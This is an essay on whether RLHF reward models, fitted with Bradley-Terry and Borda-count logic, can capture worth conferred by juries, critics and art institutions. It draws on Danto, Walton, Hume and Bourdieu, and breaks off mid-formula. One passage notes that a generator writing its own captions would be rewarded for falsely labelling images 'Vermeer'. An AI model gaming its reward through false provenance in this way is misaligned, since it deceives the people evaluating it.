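# Whether preference learning can capture values ratified by institutions rather than individuals

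## What a reward model learns and what an institution ratifies

Preference learning methods fit a statistical model to people's choices to predict which of two things a person would choose. AI developers use these methods to train chatbots and image generators on qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or good prose. People pick the better of two outputs. Developers train a reward model on many such picks so that it can score any output, then adjust the AI system until its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

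Some kinds of worth seem to come from institutions rather than from individual preferences. A novel becomes a prizewinner because a jury met and voted. A paper enters the scientific record because editors accepted it, and a legal argument becomes good law because a court adopted it. An institutional verdict is a judgement that a community issues through its recognised procedure, and people who dislike it usually still have to reckon with it. Can a model fitted to many individual choices capture this kind of worth, and if only in part, which part?

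### From a pair of answers to a score

Developers use comparisons when they have no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives "Which poem is better?" as a typical case and adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response a rater chose and the one the rater rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such records differ from the labels in a mathematical dataset because raters produce them under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

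Getting from records to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each item a score, r. The chance that a rater chooses a over b is then

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two items with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2.2 gives it about 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. Inverting the formula converts a choice rate p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

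The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. During training, it scores each response in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the rater's choice. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.11 if the predicted chance of the rater's choice was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss over many thousands of pairs, and the finished model can score responses that no rater has read. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the Bradley-Terry assumption "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

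The score then trains another model. In the simplest version the developers have a chatbot write ten or thirty responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the chatbot further on the keepers. Reinforcement learning does a similar job continuously. The chatbot produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal end point of this process. Each response ends up with a probability proportional to

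(starting probability) × exp(β × score)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. With a large β, even a small gap in score moves a great deal of probability. In the limit where the penalty disappears, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, all the probability lands on the top-scoring response.

### Where the disagreement goes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score, which assumes that raters share the same opinion and differ only by noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the method produces when this assumption is false. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most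 of whom are well off. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

They proved that under hidden context, standard preference learning gives one item a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The name comes from a voting rule associated with the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. In preference learning, an item's Borda count is its average win rate, which is the share of raters who would choose it over another item, averaged across all the other items.

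This happens because minimizing the loss makes the wins that the fitted scores predict for an item, summed over all its opponents, equal the wins it actually received. An item's rank therefore depends only on its total wins, not on which raters supplied them. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green five times and blue twice, for 7 wins. Blue beats each rival three times, for 6 wins, and green gets 2. Red has the most wins even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win three to two, so the result depended on a colour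 that nobody ranked first.

Borda count favours breadth of acceptance over depth of support. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This is awkward for art or scholarship whose admirers start out as a minority.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each item that can move freely, and none of these conditions hold in practice. In a real reward model the scores share parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model misranks a pair that every rater ranked the same way. Many developers also replace a split among raters with the majority choice before fitting the model, which leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, based on how many head-to-head contests an item wins. Borda count therefore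 describes the target of the standard method, but actual systems will deviate from it in different ways.

### Two novels and two kinds of rater

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons between novel A and novel B. General raters with no schooling in literature supply 80% of them. Judges trained in the standards of the field supply the other 20%, and they mostly prefer B.

| Source of comparisons | Share of data | Rate of choosing A | Score gap, A minus B |
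|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 80% | 70% | +0.85 |
| Trained judges | 20% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 58% | +0.32 |

A's pooled win rate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58, which gives log-odds of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = +0.32. A reward model fitted to the pool therefore puts A mildly ahead, while one fitted to the trained judges alone puts B far ahead. The pooled fit is correct, because with two items the Borda ranking follows the pooled win rate, and 58% is the right pooled win rate. B would take the lead only if trained judges supplied more than a third of the comparisons, however good their reasons for preferring it.

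Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. A writing model that starts out equally likely to write like A or B will write like A 58% of the time after training with β at 1, and about 96% of the time with β at 10.

The pooled score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A gap of +0.32 would fit equally well if there were no schools of opinion and every rater picked A 58% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the general result that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying spread of preferences, and rankings of three or more items are needed. Halpern and colleagues find, however, that two comparisons from each rater can be enough under mild conditions. This still requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

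Real data somewhat resemble the example. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. Jha treats this figure as a lower bound because unanimous pairs are easier to judge. Across the whole dataset, however, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other half the time. Both groups also ranked the six chatbots in the same order overall, so the difference between the groups disappeared in the averages. Jha suspects, but has not tested, that reward models still inherit the difference because they train on individual labels. Many datasets lack the information needed to check for such a difference. HelpSteer2, for instance,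 provides averaged scores with no record of who gave them.

One repair is to give the reward model the rater's type as an input. When nobody recorded the type, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed fitting a spread of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. They tried this on comparisons that some raters had made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With each set alone, the responses themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. With the sets pooled, they accounted for only 53%, which suggests that the pool mixed two standards. Either repair might expose the split over the novels, but the choice of which score to train on would still depend on what the trained judges' verdict is worth, and why.

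### What ratification can mean

If the trained judges sit as a prize jury and give the prize to B, one could read the verdict as a summary of the members' preferences, like a club's vote on where to go for its summer outing. On that reading, the jury can err only by miscounting. A reward model fitted to the members' choices would capture everything there is to capture, apart from quirks of the counting rule, and the only remaining dispute would be who counts as a member.

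The evidential reading treats the verdict as evidence of worth that exists independently of it. An assayer's stamp is similar, since it reports that gold is pure but doesn't make it so, and it can be wrong. If trained judges matter on this reading, it is because they recognize worth more accurately, and they deserve extra weight in proportion to how much more accurate they are. If they are accurate enough, the pooled score of +0.32 is a mistake. A reward model could in principle learn this kind of worth, provided that the judges are accurate and the marks of worth are in the text. It might even be more accurate than the jury, because fitting a model to many judges' decisions can average out their individual errors.

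On the constitutive reading, the verdict or the tradition behind it is part of what makes something worthy. A footballer is captain because the club appointed her, and even an accurate study of her play would not find the captaincy there. Literary worth is a less clear case, but a book that enters a canon acquires commentary and imitators, and later writers respond to it, so some of its worth plausibly consists in that history. Evidence for this is most likely to come from the sociology of valuation, which studies how people and organisations assign worth. A reward model that receives only the text might still predict the verdict, because juries' decisions follow patterns, but its prediction would not give the book the worth that the verdict helps create.

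The readings differ on what would have changed if the jury had chosen A. If verdicts summarise preferences, only the members' preferences would have been different. If verdicts are evidence, B would be just as good and the jury would have been wrong. If they are constitutive, A would have some of the worth that B has now. I doubt the same reading fits every prize, and more than one can apply to a single verdict.

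### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that the judgements of paid raters, called annotators, might play. Under extension, annotators answer as the system's designers would have answered with more time. The designers may overrule any label they disagree with, because it was only a guess at their own view. Under evidence, a judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something about the world (is this dose correct?) or about a community (would people find this offensive?), and the designers would be irrational to ignore it merely because they disagree. Under authority, a judgement gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, and Coyne likens such a group to a "mini-legislature".

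The roles call for different ways of running the work.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to match the designers | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among annotators | A yes or no usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the domain | By agreement among annotators | A yes or no usually suffices |
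| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who read the community well | Neither check fits | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

Coyne finds all of them in use, though developers seldom say which one they are using. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one criterion for choosing annotators was at least 75% agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant is an example of evidence, since the company let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Mixing these approaches carelessly defeats the developer's purpose. A developer who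 wants to learn a community's standards, but dismisses the annotators who disagree with the designers, will learn neither the community's view nor much about the designers'.

A prize jury fits none of these rows well. For Coyne, annotators have authority because they are a random or representative sample of the public and because the designers consent. Jurors, editors and appeal judges are not such a sample, and their authority comes from schooling, appointment and office. Coyne also recognises standards "constituted by what some community believes or values", and recommends gathering evidence about the community's views on them, much as a pollster would. That works for offensiveness, where the community's view is roughly the sum of what its members think. It works less well for an institution, which reaches its verdicts through a procedure, because those verdicts can differ from what a poll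 of the members would have found.

Coyne advises breaking annotation into separate dimensions and matching each to its proper role. For the two novels, this might mean asking general raters which book they enjoyed more and trained judges which is the greater achievement. Someone would then have to decide how much each of the two scores should count. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal leaves this open, but points out that a single pooled score also contains a weighting, which nobody chose.

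### An audit of 94 papers

Alignment researchers seldom make clear whose judgement their systems are meant to follow, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four heavily cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, most of which offered two opposed answers and a "not applicable".

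By their count, 79% of the 94 papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% name no specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, a substitution that has drawn philosophical criticism. Only 29 papers state how many raters took part.

These percentages need some discounting. All four starting papers concern learning from human preferences, so a search that begins with them will naturally find more of the same. The sample is also small and leans towards famous work. The text puts average agreement between the team's readers at around 85%, but the team's own table shows a range of 51% to 89% across the questions, with a mean near 70%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement, ranges from 0.03 to 0.54. The finding about preferences is among the more reliable ones,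 with a kappa of 0.47, while the one about definitions has 0.22. The lowest kappa is for whether values come from individual interactions or from collectives, the question that matters most for institutions. The audit is decent evidence that influential papers up to 2024 rarely identified the people behind the score, but almost no evidence on whether those papers leave any room for collective judgement.

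### Four questions for any case

When someone proposes to train a reward model on the verdicts of an institution, four questions bring out most of what is at stake.

1. Who judges? The answer should give the proportions of trained judges and general raters, and say whether the data keep them apart. With the two novels, this alone changed the winner.

2. What does the model see? A reward model usually receives a text or an image and nothing more. The judges may also have known its provenance, meaning who made it, when, in what tradition and how others received it. If the verdict turned on such facts, they are hidden context, and training will attach the credit to whatever features of the text happened to accompany them.

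3. What does the label record? It may be a rater's private liking, or an opinion about what the standards of a field require. It may also be an institutional trace, a record that verdicts leave behind, such as the name of the journal that accepted a paper. Traces are cheap and plentiful, but an acceptance can also reflect the author's fame or how many places were free that year.

4. Who may revise the verdict? If the labels extend the designers' views, the designers may. If the labels are evidence, anybody with better evidence has grounds to. Where the verdict helps to make the worth, revision belongs to the institution and its own procedure, through an appeal, say, or a later jury. A reward model's scores stay as they are until its developers collect new labels and train it again, so in practice the developers decide when a revision takes effect.

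## Objects that look alike but differ in worth

The constitutive reading is most persuasive when two objects look the same but only one has any standing. In 1964 the artist Andy Warhol exhibited stacks of plywood boxes painted to look like the cardboard cartons used to ship Brillo soap pads. In *The Artworld*, the essay that made these boxes a standard example in philosophy, Danto (1964) wrote that they cost about two thousand times as much as the cartons. He asked why Warhol's boxes were art when the ones in a supermarket stockroom were not.

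Danto explains the difference between Warhol's Brillo boxes and the company's own cartons by arguing that seeing something as art takes "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art". Materials and handiwork don't explain it, since the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without producing art, and Warhol could have used cardboard and still produced it. By 1964 one New York artist had already hung a real bed on a wall and another had painted numerals that were actual numerals rather than pictures of them, so a viewer who knew this could make sense of Warhol's boxes. Danto thinks the same boxes could not have been art fifty years earlier.

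In a second example, the two works look exactly alike. Two painters decorate the walls of a science library with murals called *Newton's First Law* and *Newton's Third Law*. Each mural is a single black horizontal line on a white background. In the first, the line is the path of a lone particle through space that continues beyond the frame. In the second, the line is the edge where two masses press against each other, so the picture consists of two solid blocks. Danto imagines a plain-spoken visitor who protests that he sees only paint, and Danto grants that the man "has overlooked nothing".

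None of this concerns merit. Danto was impressed that the Brillo box was art at all, and writes that it "may not be good, much less great art". He comes closer to merit at the end of the essay. Critics describe paintings with pairs of opposites, such as representational and non-representational. When an artist makes a new quality matter, every older painting can be described as having or lacking it, and the number of possible styles doubles. Danto calls this "retroactive enrichment". For example, Raphael's paintings gained a point of contrast when other people began to paint abstractly, although the paintings themselves had not changed.

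### A status is not a merit

The American philosopher George Dickie turned the idea into a definition in *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974), proposing that a work of art is an artefact on which someone acting for the artworld has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. Dickie's artworld consists of people in roles, such as artists, curators and critics, rather than the theories and history that make up Danto's. Definitions of this kind remain controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* contrasts them with definitions that start from aesthetic properties.

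Dickie's definition fits the philosopher John Searle's well-known general formula for institutions, "X counts as Y in context C." X is a thing or an act, Y is a status that X's physical make-up alone could not give it, and C is the setting in which people collectively accept the rule. For example, a note from the government's printing works (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle points out that a note that slips between the floorboards of the printing works is still money, even though nobody ever spends it. A perfect counterfeit is not money, however many shops accept it, because the rule concerns where the note came from. Similarly, a box that an artist presents to the public can count as art in New York in 1964, and the novel with the most jury votes counts as the prizewinner.

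The formula works much less well when Y is "good". A jury can make a novel the winner by voting for it, but if the jury also announced that the novel now counted as profound, readers could read it and disagree. Dickie accepted this. He separated the classifying sense of "work of art" from the praising sense, and allowed that a candidate for appreciation may deserve none.

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim posed a dilemma about conferring the status of art. If the people who confer it have good reasons for choosing an object, those reasons explain why the object is art, and the conferring adds little. If they have no good reasons, it is hard to see why anyone should care about the status. Dickie's defenders can reply that the status matters for its consequences, since museums conserve and critics discuss what counts as art. That reply doesn't address merit. To show that Warhol's boxes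 differ in worth from boxes that look the same, the constitutive reading also needs the premise that merit depends partly on facts outside the object.

### How history gets into what we see

In "Categories of Art" (1970), Kendall Walton starts from the idea that people see a work as a member of some category, and that the category affects how the work strikes them. *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) explains his three kinds of feature. A standard feature, such as flatness in paintings, is one that a work would tend not to belong to the category without. A variable feature, such as choice of colour, makes no difference to membership. A contra-standard feature, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tends to disqualify the work. Viewers take standard features for granted and find expression mostly in the other two kinds.

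Walton's best-known example is a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, moulded in a relief that varies from one to another. People there would see Picasso's canvas as a perfectly flat guernica. The figures that strike us as violent would be familiar to them from every other guernica, so the flatness would stand out, and they might well find the work cold or lifeless.

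Walton rejected the conclusion that the painting is simply violent for us and lifeless for them, because critics and audiences treat some judgements of art as mistaken. He held that a work has the qualities it appears to have when people perceive it in the correct category. Four considerations count towards a category being correct: the work has many of the category's standard features, it seems better in that category than in others, the artist intended or expected people to see it that way, and the artist's society recognised the category. The last two are historical facts that people cannot learn just by looking at the work.

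With one more step, about worth, the argument runs as follows.

1. How lively, serene or crude a work is depends on the category in which it is correctly perceived.
2. The correct category depends partly on the work's history.
3. Two objects can look identical and have different histories.
4. A work's artistic worth depends partly on qualities such as liveliness.
5. So two objects that look identical can differ in worth.

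Walton's argument is strong, but it supports only a limited role for institutions. It relies partly on the artist's intention, which, unlike a society's recognition of a category, is not a communal fact. When the composer Arnold Schoenberg wrote his first twelve-tone pieces, no community yet recognised such music, but Walton held that listeners should hear them as twelve-tone works because Schoenberg meant them that way. The argument also does not require a jury or an academy to rule on anything. It therefore supports the part of the constitutive reading that concerns traditions, but not the part that concerns verdicts.

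Savčić discusses Nick Zangwill's objection that "lifeless for a guernica" and "lively for a painting" may describe the same degree of liveliness, just as a seal can be dynamic for a Minoan seal yet tamer than most Mycenaean ones. Savčić finds it implausible that all artworks sit on one such scale. In any case, Zangwill limits the objection to abstract works that don't depend on context, and accepts that history matters for many others. Walton's view therefore still applies to Warhol's boxes.

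Daniel Nathan's objection matters more for machine learning. He accepts that categories matter but thinks that a work's visible or audible features are usually enough to identify the right one. Even with Schoenberg, he argues, a sensitive critic could have noticed that the music fitted no existing category and proposed a new one. Walton replied that any work fits countless absurd categories, and that only history rules them out. A piece by Stravinsky, for example, fits the category of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds.

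Walton seems right about what makes a category correct, and Nathan about how people normally identify it. Fifty years later, in *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton agreed that viewers mostly "look and see", often without checking any history, and frequently get the category right. A reward model trained on images could also get it right in ordinary cases, but it would fail where a work's appearance doesn't match its history.

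### What a forgery lacks

Forgers create that situation. In the late 1930s a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a newly discovered Vermeer, after a leading authority had praised it as a masterpiece. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. His confession did not change how the painting looked, which raises the question of whether the painting became worse.

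Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that van Meegeren's confession took nothing away from the appearance of his forged Vermeer. If people had been right to find the painting beautiful, the confession couldn't make it ugly. Lessing thought it lacked originality, because Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren had copied the result. Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), thought the confession also changed how people look at the picture. Knowing that two pictures have different makers gives a viewer a reason to look for differences and a way to learn to see them. Once scholars had grouped the known van Meegerens together, even amateurs could tell them from Vermeers. Walton adds that viewers rarely see a work as "a thing forged", but the fact of forgery may change which category is correct for the work, and therefore which qualities it really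 has.

Goodman treats provenance as a clue that leads to visible faults, which fits the evidential reading, while Lessing treats history as part of the achievement itself, which fits the constitutive one. Neither account makes the experts' verdict constitutive. The authority who authenticated the painting was wrong about who had painted it, and the museum's purchase didn't turn it into a Vermeer. Searle's counterfeit note likewise stays counterfeit while it fools the bank.

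### Good critics, and why anyone should listen

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume observed that tastes vary enormously, yet some comparisons between writers are plainly absurd, so there must be a standard. He located it in the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing many works and freedom from prejudice. Their authority comes from these traits rather than from an appointment, so a prize jury has it only so far as its members have the traits.

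It is less clear whether such critics detect merit or define it. Hume tells a story, adapted from *Don Quixote*, about two men who taste wine from a large cask. One finds a hint of leather in it and the other a hint of iron, and the bystanders laugh at both. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key was there all along, so the tasters did detect iron and leather, but this doesn't prove that the wine was good.

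Hume denies that beauty is a quality in objects, though he thinks nature has fitted certain qualities in objects to produce the feeling of beauty. He compares beauty with colour, since an object's true colour is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye. So good critics detect the qualities, and the responses of people in good condition make those qualities count as beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that his wording invites conflicting readings.

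If good critics only detected merit, they could all miss it, as a whole generation of doctors might miss a disease. On Hume's view, however, once well-qualified critics agree across centuries and countries, there seems to be nothing left for them to be wrong about, so in that limited sense their verdict defines merit. This year's jury may still be prejudiced or swayed by fashion, and Hume trusted the "durable admiration" that outlasts such things. Because training labels record actual verdicts like that jury's, his view supports the evidential reading of them.

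Hume also asked critics to judge a work from the point of view of its intended audience. A critic who knows nothing about that audience can't do this, so even Hume's critics need to know something about a work's provenance.

Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that the real problem with Hume's standard is explaining why, even if ideal critics exist and love late Beethoven, someone who is happy with other music should care. He answers that when works have pleased people across many generations and cultures, this is a sign that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. The people who get the most from such works are good guides to what else might be rewarding, so an ordinary listener has a reason to follow them in the hope of enjoying more than she does now.

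On this reading, critics' approval is useful as evidence of a work's merit, but it gives a weaker reason to bother with the work to someone who will never acquire the taste. Hume allowed that a man of twenty may prefer Ovid and a man of fifty Tacitus without either being mistaken. Levinson's question of why a reader should bother with a novel is harder for the constitutive reading to answer, because it doesn't help her to be told that the novel's merit consists in critics having approved it.

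### Identical inputs, identical scores

Danto and Walton together give good reason to think that objects that look the same can differ in standing and even in merit, whatever one makes of Hume. A reward model that receives only how objects look can't represent such a difference.

Suppose a photograph of Warhol's boxes and a photograph of the stockroom cartons are identical, pixel for pixel. The reward model computes its score from the pixels, so both get the same score. The difference between the scores is zero, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each photograph a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or 50%, of being preferred. The loss on the comparison is −ln(0.5) = ln 2, about 0.69, whichever one the judges chose. A model with information that distinguished the two could bring the loss close to zero if the judges all chose Warhol's boxes, or to an average of 0.33 if 90% of them did.

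More data of the same kind won't help, because any change to the parameters that raises one object's score raises the other's by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the training algorithm learns nothing from the comparison.

A preference model that receives the same image for Warhol's boxes and the ordinary cartons can learn from comparisons with other objects, but it learns the wrong value for both. Suppose judges prefer Warhol's boxes to a competent still life 90% of the time, and the cartons to the same still life 20% of the time. If the two comparisons are equally common, the model learns that the shared image wins 55% of the time.

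| Object | Rate of beating the still life | Score gap if fitted separately | Score gap from pixels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhol's boxes | 90% | +2.20 | +0.20 |
| Stockroom cartons | 20% | −1.39 | +0.20 |

Provenance is hidden context here, and developers might not notice the problem. If one comparison in a hundred involves an identical pair, the minimum loss on those pairs adds only about 0.007 to the average loss.

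Exact duplicates are rare, and a photograph of a forgery will differ from one of the original in many pixels. A model can then separate the two using a crack in the varnish or the lighting in the gallery. A model that did this would fit the training data but be useless for judging the next forgery.

Adding a caption to each image, such as "Andy Warhol, exhibited in New York, 1964" or "carton, supermarket stockroom", makes the inputs differ, so the reward model can score them differently. The rest of the method stays the same. The limit therefore comes from the model's inputs rather than the pairwise format. A model trained to predict a jury's marks out of ten from the same uncaptioned photographs would have the same limit.

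### Why a generator can't award itself a history

Developers usually want a reward model so that they can train a generator, and provenance creates a new problem in that training. If the generator writes its own captions, training will reward it for labeling every image "Vermeer, about 1665." The developers have to write truthful captions themselves, and these will be roughly the same for every output: this model made the image, this year, in response to this request.

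Suppose the score is the sum of one part for appearance and one for provenance. Training weights each output by exp(β × score). All the candidates have the same provenance, so that part of the score multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled into probabilities that add up to 1. The generator ends up the same as if the developers had left provenance out of the score.

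Walton's argument suggests that the two parts won't simply add, because the category changes which features count as lively or dull. An honest caption would then affect training, perhaps for the better, since the reward model could score the image as new machine-made work instead of as a lost old master. Walton also distinguished etchings, which a printmaker must produce by a particular process, from apparent etchings, which only have to look right. Even with an honest caption, the generator controls only the pixels, so it can produce any number of apparent etchings but no real ones.

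Savčić draws a stronger conclusion from AICAN, an image generator that researchers at Rutgers University trained on more than 80,000 works of Western art. Its training rewarded images that looked like art and penalised those that fitted a known style. Viewers often mistook its images for human work. Savčić argues that because AICAN has no intentions and its novel images belong to no recognised category, nothing makes one way of seeing them correct, just as one person may find a cloud menacing and another find it serene without either being wrong.

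That conclusion probably holds for the case Savčić chose, in which no artist intervened. It is less convincing when a person writes a detailed prompt and picks one image out of fifty, since that person has intentions about how others should see the image. Categories also become established over time, and people can give a machine's output a history after it is made. In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which an art collective had produced with a generator, for $432,500. The auction house, the buyer and the critics who wrote about the sale gave the picture a place in the history of art after it had been generated.

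### Should a generator share our taste?

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, questions whether developers should want AI taste to match human taste closely. Proposals for aligning AI often refer to human values or preferences in general, she observes, so they cover aesthetic values whether or not this was intended. Her doctoral thesis, *Art-ificial* (Helliwell, 2022), considers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it would learn from human behaviour. Picasso's friends were baffled by *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* and hostile to it, and van Gogh had little success in his lifetime. A machine built to Russell's design would have responded to such reactions by painting something more agreeable.

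Helliwell therefore sides with the philosopher Martin Peterson, who holds that AI should share some human values but not all of them. She makes an exception for creativity, where a mismatch could leave people unable to recognise what a machine can do. She also argues that machine taste may well differ from ours, citing experiments in which image classifiers relied on texture where people rely on shape. The classifiers labelled a cat with elephant's skin an elephant. Those experiments date from the 2010s and are weak evidence about current models, but the argument from van Gogh doesn't depend on them.

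Helliwell's claim has drawn little direct criticism so far. *Position* (2025), a paper against aligning image generators to a universal aesthetic, cites it in support. Savčić disputes a different claim of Helliwell's, that it is hard to see why a urinal can be art if an algorithm's output can't. Savčić replies that Marcel Duchamp's urinal, *Fountain* (1917), is significant because it is ordinary and lacks aesthetic appeal, whereas generated images attract attention because people find them appealing.

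In *The Art of Misalignment*, a 2025 AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview with Helliwell, one of the hosts raised a more basic objection. The host suggested that people may have valued beauty and complexity all along, and that innovative artists merely show them new ways of achieving these. A machine that served those deeper values would then be fully aligned and could still paint like van Gogh. Helliwell answered that a system which learns from behaviour has no access to values that people haven't yet discovered in themselves. Her reply is fair for reward models, whose labels record the choices people made on a particular day. But it also narrows her conclusion, because van Gogh's reputation rests on human judgement too, even though that judgement came later. Her example is evidence against matching present taste, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should answer to human taste in the long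 run.

A developer can't simply reward unpopular work instead, because most of what the public ignored in van Gogh's day has stayed ignored for good reason. But the developer can control how strongly training favors high-scoring styles, which is set by β. Suppose an unusual style makes up 1% of a generator's output and scores one point below the usual style. With β at 1, training cuts its share to about 0.4%, and later critics will still come across it. With β at 10, its share falls to about one image in two million. Van Gogh's unsold canvases survived until people wanted them, but a generator trained that hard would almost never produce comparable work.

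## How galleries and other people's choices make reputations

Van Gogh's paintings looked the same after he became famous as when hardly anyone wanted them, so their standing changed because of what other people did. The sociology of valuation studies how such changes happen and why they last, but mostly leaves open whether the worth is deserved. This research matters for reward models because the people who supply pairwise comparisons grew up among reputations that others had already made.

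### How worth gets made and kept

In *Toward a Comparative Sociology of Valuation and Evaluation*, Lamont (2012) reviews more than half a dozen bodies of research that had developed separately, on subjects from baseball to academic peer review. She distinguishes valuation, which gives something worth, from evaluation, which assesses the worth it has, and observes that people usually do both at once. A critic who calls a painting path-breaking is assessing it and also trying to persuade other critics. If they agree, the painting gains standing.

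For Lamont, this process is social because people need some shared reference points for comparison, negotiate over the criteria and over who may judge, and compare one item with another. A preference dataset records only the comparisons. Its developers settled the criteria and the judges beforehand, when they wrote the instructions and recruited the raters. In peer review, by contrast, judges often notice new criteria as they read the proposals. If judges rate proposals against outside criteria, every proposal can get the top mark, but if they rank them, one proposal can rise only when another falls. Lamont reports that the choice between rating and ranking affects how much judges trade favours and how many different standards they tolerate.

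Some of her examples show how much of a reputation can come from outside the work. American critics helped turn Hollywood films from a commercial product into an art form by borrowing French film theory and treating directors as authors. Among painter-etchers of the early twentieth century, a lasting reputation depended on things that can't be seen in an etching, such as self-promotion, leaving enough work behind, and having survivors with a stake in the artist's reputation.

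The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the most influential account of how artistic reputations are made. In *The Rules of Art*, he describes how nineteenth-century French literature broke away from the state academies. After that, no single body could decree good taste, and writers, critics and publishers fought over it. Bourdieu calls the granting of standing "consecration". When a respected dealer exhibits an unknown painter, the dealer's reputation improves the painter's, and the more respected the dealer is, the more the painter gains.

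Bourdieu thinks the power to consecrate belongs to the whole set of relations among artists, dealers and critics, which he calls a field, and that it is a mistake to look for a first consecrator. A dealer's name carries weight because of the artists on the dealer's list, whose names carry weight partly because the dealer shows them. Critics depend on their own positions in the same way. The power to consecrate lasts only while the people in the field believe in it. Bourdieu compares art to court dress, which lost its value when the court disappeared.

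Bourdieu makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that prestige is circular, with each member of the field drawing standing from the others. The second is that an artwork's value consists only of collective belief. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that the members of the field judge art well.

### Half a million careers

The circularity has an exact counterpart in mathematics, which Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) used in *Quantifying reputation and success in art* to measure the prestige of galleries and museums. Their data covered 496,354 artists in 143 countries from 1980 to 2016, with almost 500,000 gallery exhibitions and 290,000 museum exhibitions. They built a network of galleries and museums in which each link from one to another is weighted by the number of artists who showed at the first and later at the second.

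An institution's prestige is its eigenvector centrality in this network. In its basic form, the measure gives every institution a score that satisfies

score of j = (1/λ) × the sum, over every institution i, of (artists who moved from i to j) × (score of i)

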